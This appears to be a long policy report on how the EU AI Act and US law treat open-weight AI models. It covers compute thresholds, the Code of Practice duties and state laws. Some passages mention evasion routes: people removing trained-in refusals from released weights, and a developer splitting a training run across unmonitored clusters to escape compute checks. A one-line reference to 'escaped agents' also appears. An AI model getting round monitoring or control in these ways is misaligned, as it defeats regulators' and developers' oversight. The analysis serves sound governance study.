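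Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can arrive long before release. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The same concern explains why the open-source exemption doesn't cover models that meet the threshold. Openness can replace some paperwork but not a risk assessment, since a dangerous model can't be kept off people's machines once it is published.

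A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason, since a model with safeguards still has a risk to manage.

This last argument creates a problem for open models, because the Commission measures "most advanced" against the best models at the time and expects that standard to rise. Suppose a developer finishes an open model that is six months behind the best closed ones, which is roughly where Raschka places Ergo. The developer could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, even though it has the capabilities that put closed models in that group six months earlier. The developers of those closed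 models could monitor their use, but the open model's developer could not. If the Commission accepted the argument, it could still designate the model later, but by then the developer would be unable to perform some of the duties.

The Commission had planned to review the classification rules this year. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February prioritized reviewing the compute threshold and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. This order is unfortunate for open models because the criteria on registered users need the most revision.

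### What the strictest duties mean once weights are public

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout the model's life, starting when the main training run begins.

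The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55. The table lists that last chapter's ten commitments and marks what changes after a model's weights are released.

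| Commitment | Measures | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, apply and update a plan for managing systemic risk | Possible |
| 2. Identifying risks | List the model's systemic risks and describe how harm could occur | Possible |
| 3. Analysing risks | Evaluate the model, then model and estimate the risks | Possible |
| | Monitor the model after release | Hard; impossible for use on private machines |
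| 4. Accepting risks | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Possible |
| | Restrict or withdraw the model if they are not | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Filter training data and train the model to refuse | Only in new versions; others can undo the training |
| | Filter inputs and outputs, and limit who has access | Impossible outside the developer's own service |
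| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the weights from theft | No longer applies |
| 7. Model report | Report the risks and safeguards to the AI Office and keep the report current | Hard where updates depend on monitoring |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign staff, money and oversight | Possible |
| 9. Serious incidents | Find, investigate and report incidents | Hard; the developer may never hear of them |
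| 10. Documentation | Keep records and publish summaries where needed | Possible |

Once a model's weights are released, its developer can still take measures that mostly help to understand and record the risk, but can no longer take those that would reduce it after something has gone wrong.

The Code sensibly ends the security duty when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then download them. Until then the duty applies in full, because a theft would put the model into circulation before the developer had finished testing it. Signatories also don't have to apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, even if another company released it.

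Incident reporting is harder to apply to open models because the developer may not learn that its model was involved. The Code gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen days for some other harms, counted from when it learns of its model's involvement. A company that hosts its own model can find the attacker's requests in its logs. If criminals use a downloaded copy to shut down a water plant, the developer may learn of it only from the news, or not at all. If it never finds out, it misses no deadline and the AI Office gets no report from it. The AI Office might learn more from companies that host open models for others, but they don't have this reporting duty for models they only host.

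The Code's most demanding commitment concerns safety mitigations. It calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, including further training meant to remove them, and developers should take their release method into account. If a model has a serious dangerous ability, training it to refuse requests wouldn't meet that standard if people could easily remove the refusals. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the ability, that a safeguard survives tampering, or that the remaining risk is acceptable without any safeguard. A developer that can't show any of these should not release the model under the Code.

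The chapter does not ban open weights, but a strict reading could prevent the release of a very capable open model. How often that would happen depends on how much risk counts as acceptable. Signatories set that level themselves, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, so two developers with the same test results could reach opposite decisions about release.

Two parts of the Code suit open releases well. The first is its suggestion of staged access, which can include withholding the weights initially. A developer that runs its model as a service for some months can see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights, which is irreversible. Moonshot's 12-day delay was too short to learn much. The second is its call for developers to give independent evaluators access to their models after release. Publishing the weights largely provides this access.

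### Who has signed

The first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included several companies that publish model weights, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. Companies can join later.

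That list of signatories includes Amazon and Mistral but not Moonshot or Z.ai. These four companies developed the four leading open-weight models of late 2026.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any legal duty. The European Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine.

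A separate code on labelling AI-generated content causes some confusion. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by August 2026, including Meta but none of the main Chinese model developers. The article also says that Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more automatically face the full systemic-risk duties. The Act has no such rule. It presumes systemic risk based on training compute, and parameter count is only one of the criteria for designation.

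### Is the exemption too wide or too narrow?

Critics can argue that the exemption is too wide for three reasons. First, a developer can qualify while disclosing little about its data, so the public gets less transparency than "open-source" suggests. Second, a European company that builds a product on an exempt model has no right to the documentation it would get for a closed one, even when it needs that information to comply with the Act. Third, an exempt model that falls just short of the systemic-risk tier may still be useful to criminals, but Article 55 does not require its developer to test for this.

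Other critics say the exemption gives open developers too little relief. A small non-profit still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content if its model is in scope. The payment test denies the exemption to companies that fund free releases by charging large customers, which is one of the few ways to pay for an expensive training run. Open models that pose systemic risk get no exemption, even though their developers have fewer ways to meet the duties than closed competitors do.

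Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, makes this complaint more broadly. He argues that AI safety proposals often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens next, which is often not how open development works. He writes mainly about California, where open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to change bills without abandoning their safety aims. He also describes a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations that asks for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open weights. Many of the signers have a commercial interest in open models, but the Code's measures on monitoring and withdrawal show that the mismatch he describes is real.

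The exemption matters less than the dispute over it suggests. It spares developers from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative, and it applies only to models that the Act treats as less dangerous. Narrowing it would give the AI Office more paperwork about small models and do almost nothing about the leading ones. Requiring exempt developers to publish their evaluation results would be a modest but worthwhile change. Most already have these results, and the companies that build on their models would benefit from them.

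Whether the right models end up in the systemic-risk tier matters much more, and there the Act relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November open letter to EU leaders that criticises the Act's strictest duties for this reliance. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote the letter with support from researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and evaluation results. Open weights make evaluation results easier to check, since anyone with the hardware can repeat an evaluation on the published model. But nobody can work out the training compute from the weights alone, because it also depends on how much text the developer used.

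### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of them alters the open-source exemption. The consolidated text also keeps the same duties for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ threshold and designation procedure.

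The most important change here is in who supervises products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider makes both. If Mistral builds a chatbot on its own open model, the AI Office oversees the model and the chatbot. If an unrelated company builds a chatbot on Mistral's weights, the rule doesn't apply, and a national authority will usually supervise it.

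The rules for general-purpose models have arrived in stages:

- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply to new models, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order measures up to a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- 2 August 2027: developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.

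The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. These could be useful for open models, because an outsider who finds a dangerous ability in published weights may know more about it than the developer.

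In public, the Commission has since concentrated on accidents at companies known for closed models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In November, the Commission sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, as Uuk reports. The threat of a recall is credible against a company that runs its model on its own servers, but much weaker when thousands of people already have the files.

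The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for its safety unit in the autumn. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. A small team has good reason to start with the companies that had the most visible incidents, but the open-weight releases of October to December went ahead, so any check the AI Office makes on them now comes after publication.

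Developers of older open-weight models have longer to comply, until August 2027. They don't have to retrain their models or make them unlearn material if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, or if information about the training data no longer exists. By then, however, they must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

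## Do training-compute thresholds catch the open models that matter?

The AI Act's strictest duties depend heavily on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. US state laws on the most advanced models set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as did a 2023 federal order that President Trump later revoked. Several of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 fall below both thresholds, at least when only the compute of their main training run is counted.

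### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of a training-compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the total before the model exists, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users, because it has to reserve its chips before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists other advantages. Compute is easy to calculate. It rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. And a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the developer's secrets.

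Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability. As compute grows, prediction errors shrink in a regular way, described by scaling laws, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. A developer who avoids the threshold by using less compute with the same methods therefore usually gets a weaker model.

A large training run is hard to hide entirely, but outside checks have limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could spread one run across many small, unmonitored clusters. A company that owns its chips has no cloud supplier to confirm its compute figures, and the AI Office can't inspect a data centre in China. Some companies don't track their exact compute total, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

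### The formula, worked for six open models

Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The 6 reflects about six operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four.

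*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports both figures for the team's open models. The 32B model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. It has 32.2 billion parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 32.2 billion × 22 trillion, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other five models in the table have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The DeepSeek figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). All the totals cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

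| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²³ | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 21 | 21% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 | 25% | 2% |
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) | 32.2 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43 | 43% | 4% |
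| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43 | 43% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97 | 97% | 10% |

The formula omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. When applied only to pre-training, it also omits later training and the compute used to generate artificial training text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, including a middle training stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens would add roughly 13% to the estimate.

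All six models are well above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. This threshold excludes very few models. The smallest K2-Horizon model, built for phones, falls below it at about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, but one of the Commission's own examples passes with only 600 million parameters because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The 10²⁶ threshold has the opposite problem, since none of the six models exceeds a tenth of it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed the threshold, and extrapolates that around 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027.

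The EU's 10²⁵ line is just above V4-Pro and far above DeepSeek's Flash models, the family that the FBI found most often on attackers' Artex installations. Both Flash models in the table are below half of the line. Staying below the line is therefore poor evidence that a release is harmless. This doesn't prove that the line is wrong, because the systemic-risk tier was never meant to cover every model that criminals find useful.

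Outsiders can't do the same calculation for some of the leading models. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for the July release, gives 104 billion active parameters. The number of training tokens appears to be unpublished, and genaiassembling's detailed review of the design, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, doesn't give it either. K3 would cross 10²⁵ at about 16 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that its predecessor used 15.5 trillion, and the same number would leave K3 just short. With DeepSeek's 33 to 45 trillion, K3 would reach 2.1 to 2.8 × 10²⁵. It is therefore probably over the EU threshold, but nobody outside Moonshot can show that it is. K3 is very unlikely to have reached 10²⁶ through pre-training, which would have taken about 160 trillion tokens. If Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on K3's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the newer model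 too.

Amazon's Ergo has the same gap. It would cross the EU line at about 30 trillion tokens.

### How a mixture-of-experts model stays under the line

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. Together, the experts can store a great deal of knowledge, but training compute depends only on the ones used for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters. If every token used all of them, pre-training would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above even the US states' threshold.

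A dense model of that size would presumably be more capable, so the design isn't purely a loophole. *K2-Horizon* offers a fairer comparison because the team trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had one-seventh of the active parameters, and it matched the dense model or came within a few points on every benchmark the team ran. Other changes in its design explain part of that result. Still, it reached nearly the same ability with 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 4.3 × 10²⁴ for the dense model.

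Other efficiency improvements have the same effect. DeepSeek reports that the pre-trained version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the compute. Moonshot claims that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If that is right, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the newer methods achieves about as much as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the older ones, and a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it would have caught a year earlier.

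Older models can exceed the compute threshold and still be much weaker than newer ones. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI list of 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2025. One was Mistral's Large 2, which is much weaker than V4-Pro.

### What the total leaves out

Several common techniques make a model more capable without adding much to the compute total that the formula gives. The Commission's guidelines say that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used after pre-training, but they make exceptions.

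| Use of compute | Does it add to the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model that scores answers | No |
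| Evaluations and failed experiments | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

Distillation is the largest exception, because the teacher's training may have taken many times more compute than the small model's. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model trained by distillation for the first 95% of its pre-training. For each token, its developers recorded the 256 highest scores that a bigger model, Muse Spark, gave to possible continuations, and trained the small model to reproduce them. Under the EU guidelines, Muse Spark's training would not count toward the small model's total compute. The Commission's reason is practical, since a developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's teacher. But the exception also applies when the developer trained the teacher itself and knows exactly how much compute that took.

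K2-Horizon's pre-training data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which is text that another model wrote for training. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a hypothetical generator with 30 billion active parameters would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP to write them. If the developer kept only one sample in ten, generation would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the pre-training of any K2-Horizon model. A developer has to count all of this compute if it keeps the data private, but the K2-Horizon team publishes its data, so it could argue that it doesn't have to.

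Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should ignore training after the main run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and at most 14% in the cases they knew. But the same article cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, so their small share of compute was already a weak reason to ignore them. Developers also now do much more training after the main run, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to favour the attempts that succeed. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained and evaluated K3 using 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model could attempt tasks.

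These counting rules could decide V4-Pro's status, because another 3% of training compute would take it past 10²⁵. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one model. On a literal reading, the specialists are teachers and DeepSeek may leave out the compute used to train them. The K2-Horizon team merged the weights of its five specialists instead, so it has to count the compute used to train them. The rules thus treat similar work differently depending on how the developer combines the results. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵.

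Users can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging approach and finds that none of them covers this run-time compute. The omission matters because, in DeepSeek's results, V4-Flash with a larger reasoning budget performs about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, despite using a quarter of the pre-training compute. V4-Flash still trails on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks, so run-time compute only partly substitutes for training compute.

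Nobody can limit how long a downloaded copy runs. Ansari's proposed controls on run-time use mostly rely on the companies that host models, and he treats local use as a gap in those controls.

### Other ways to decide which models need scrutiny

Legislators could use a different trigger or combine several. The candidates differ most when the developer is abroad or unknown.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Cost and timing | Foreign or anonymous release |
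|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Dangerous ability, however the developer produced it | Abilities that testers don't look for or fail to bring out | High; needs experts and a trained model | Works well once the weights are public, but too late to stop the release |
| Number of users | Models that many people depend on | A dangerous model with few users | Low for a hosted service; known only after release | Poor; downloads don't show how many people use a model |
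| Developer revenue | Large companies that can afford the duties | Start-ups, non-profits and state-funded laboratories | Low where accounts are public; known before release | Poor for private foreign companies, useless for anonymous ones |
| Spending on training | Expensive training runs | Efficient or distilled models | Moderate; needs an audit | Poor; the regulator can't check the books |
| Case-by-case designation | Any model the authority has reason to worry about | Models it overlooks or reaches too late | High per model; usually after release | Possible if the developer is known, but hard to enforce |

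Revenue is an especially poor test for identifying dangerous open-weight models. A developer can give away a very capable model and earn almost nothing from it, and the harm a stranger does with the model has no connection to the developer's income. A revenue test is still useful for deciding which developers can afford heavy duties.

Spending is more closely linked to a model's capability, but mainly because it pays for compute, so it has most of compute's weaknesses. It also falls when chips get cheaper, even if the model is just as capable.

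Designation lets the Commission correct for a bad threshold, which is valuable for a model like V4.1-Flash. But the developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. For an open-weight model, that will often be after publication, and the Commission has no way to contact an anonymous developer. The rule is stricter for a developer that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and doesn't report it. Its duties apply from the moment the model passed that threshold, and the Commission can fine it.

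Capability tests are the most direct measure of what regulators care about, and the only trigger in the table that works for an anonymous release. Heim and Koessler reject them as a first filter because nobody can run them early enough, and user numbers also come too late. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the compute total for improvements in efficiency. It would narrow the difference between K2 and K3, but regulators would need a reliable measure of each developer's methods, which is much harder to get than a count of operations.

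### The case for compute as a first filter

Critics have good evidence that compute is a crude measure of risk. Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure risk well if it only selects the models that a regulator should examine. Tests can then determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction and advises against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

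This defence is stronger for open weights than for closed models, because compute is the only measure of the model itself that can trigger a notice well before publication. A false alarm means only some paperwork for the developer and perhaps an argument with the Commission. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms but concludes that lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

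The same reasoning suggests that 10²⁵ is too high for open releases, because a regulator can't undo the release of a model that the threshold missed. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ would have covered V4.1-Flash, V4-Pro and the dense K2-Horizon model. Lowering it to 2 × 10²⁴ would have added V4-Flash and the largest K2-Horizon model. But Heim and Koessler point out that as chips and methods improve, a low threshold covers more and more small developers, many with harmless models.

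A sensible compromise would attach few duties to the lower threshold. Developers who plan to publish the weights of a model above it would notify the AI Office and run a short, standard set of capability tests, and only the test results would trigger the strict duties. The Commission can already adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks without a new law. The tests should allow generous run-time compute, since people who download the model can use as much as they like.

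## What does US law in force require when weights are published?

No federal law in force requires a developer to get permission, run tests or notify anyone before publishing a model's weights. California has required some disclosure from developers of the largest models since 1 January 2026, and a similar New York law starts on 1 January 2027. Federal export controls can cover private weights, but they generally stop applying once the weights are published.

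### Federal policy since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, assessed the marginal risk of publishing weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and to keep the ability to act, which could include restricting access to weights if the risks grew.

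President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to release them. It treated open models as a way to spread American technology abroad, and proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. The two documents differ more in tone than in substance, since neither restricted anything. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the kind of monitoring NTIA wanted, although CAISI made them after Z.ai and Moonshot had launched the models.

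Neither document is binding, nor is the testing scheme that followed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. In August the White House reportedly showed companies a framework for these reviews that leaves out American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) says the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open models may have to take part later if their abilities increase sharply. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders don't know which models it covers.

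The exemption is defensible while open models trail closed ones, because the government will usually have tested a closed model of similar ability some months earlier. But testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion piece, opposes a ban on open models but argues that they should be subject to requirements to reduce risk. A second executive order, in September, came with an industry accord. At its launch, the vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

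Federal support for open models is modest so far. The Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative promotes open-weight models, and Hedlin wants the government to build on it. He proposes that agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to customise or self-host a model. He also wants the government to promise to pay any American developer whose open model meets set performance and safety standards, which he says would take tens of billions of dollars to work. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security doesn't include open-weight AI.

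### Limits on the government's own use of Chinese models

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Several states had already banned DeepSeek's app from government devices.

Congress is considering much wider limits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate proposal for the next defence act that names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The proposal also covers "derivative models", which are made from a restricted model by further training, distillation, compression or merging. A separate House bill would apply to the whole federal government and to software built on restricted models. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

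The clause on derivatives would affect many American companies, because so many large US open models are adapted from Chinese ones. It would also be hard to enforce. An agency can compare two sets of weights to see whether one is a lightly modified version of the other, but distillation produces new weights, so the agency would depend heavily on what the seller told it.

None of this stops a private company from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro and building a product on it. Some officials have suggested going further in response to claims that Chinese developers distilled American models without permission. The legal publication Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Zhou found no such action by October.

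### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

The act has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and that plainly includes publishing the weights.

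| Duty | Which developers | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Above $500 million | Continues, but no plan can bring copies back |
| Protect unreleased weights from theft, as part of that plan | Above $500 million | Ends for that model |
| Publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use | All | Due by release; a substantially changed version needs a new one |
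| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Above $500 million | Due by release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Above $500 million | Continues |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All | Continues, but only for incidents the developer discovers |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | All | Continues |

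A developer that releases weights can easily meet the act's disclosure duties, because it can finish most of that work beforehand. The act doesn't require a particular test result, so a developer may publish the weights of a model it has described as dangerous if its own plan allows that. But the developer must follow its plan, so a company that promised to withhold any model above some level of hacking ability and then published one would break the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

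Publishing weights weakens the incident-reporting requirement more than any other. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer that never learns of an incident has nothing to report. The act partly makes up for this by having California's Office of Emergency Services take reports from the public too.

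The definition of an incident also suits open weights poorly. One category is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If the licence lets everyone download and change the weights, little access or modification is unauthorised. Harm from a catastrophic risk still counts, but the act limits that term to risks such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The reported Artex attacks appear to fall far short of that.

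People who alter a published model mostly have no duties. The California act covers a developer only if it used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations itself, so someone who uses little compute to remove a model's refusals and then republishes it does not have to report to the state.

The same threshold excludes most of the original developers, because even large open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro fall far below it. Although SB 53 covers openly released models, it probably applies to few or none of the leading ones for now.

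### New York's RAISE Act

Unlike SB 53, the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. That clause would have affected developers of open weights most, because they can't rely on system-level safeguards.

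Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban and brought most of the act into line with California's, including the compute and revenue thresholds. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

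Since the duties start on 1 January 2027, they did not apply when Amazon published Ergo.

Congress could still override both laws, and bills that would do so are pending. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

### What SB 1047 would have done

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every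 year.

The most important part for open weights covered derivatives, which included modified versions and plain copies. The developer had to take reasonable care that these, too, didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer that relied on trained-in refusals would have had to consider what would happen if someone removed them. Responsibility passed to a downstream modifier only if the modifier spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on further training, far more than it takes to remove refusals.

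Open-source developers objected especially to the requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down completely. Lawmakers limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, which made compliance possible. The final bill kept the duty of care, which would probably have discouraged some developers from releasing weights because they couldn't predict how others would use them.

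Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection looks stronger in 2026 than it did then, since SB 1047 would not have covered V4-Pro either. But he then signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### How export controls apply to weights

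The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a developer needs a licence depends on three questions.

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They generally exclude software and information that someone has already published.
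2. Is there an export? Sending the item abroad is one. So is a "deemed export", which happens when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as shipping it to that person's home country.
3. Does this export need a licence? It does if the Bureau's control list requires one for that item and destination, or if the buyer or use is on a restricted list. The Bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and, as Lawfare explains, without the usual period for public comment.

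Publishing Ergo's weights changed how US export rules apply to them. While Amazon kept the weights private, sending them to an engineer in another country would have been an export, though it would probably not have needed a licence for most destinations, because no enforced entry on the control list covered weights. The weights became published once Amazon put the files on a public site, so Amazon needs no licence when someone in Beijing downloads them.

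The exclusion applies only to material that people may pass on without restriction, so a model whose licence limits redistribution might not qualify, even if anyone can download it. The Bureau can also narrow the exclusion by regulation, and has done so for some encryption software.

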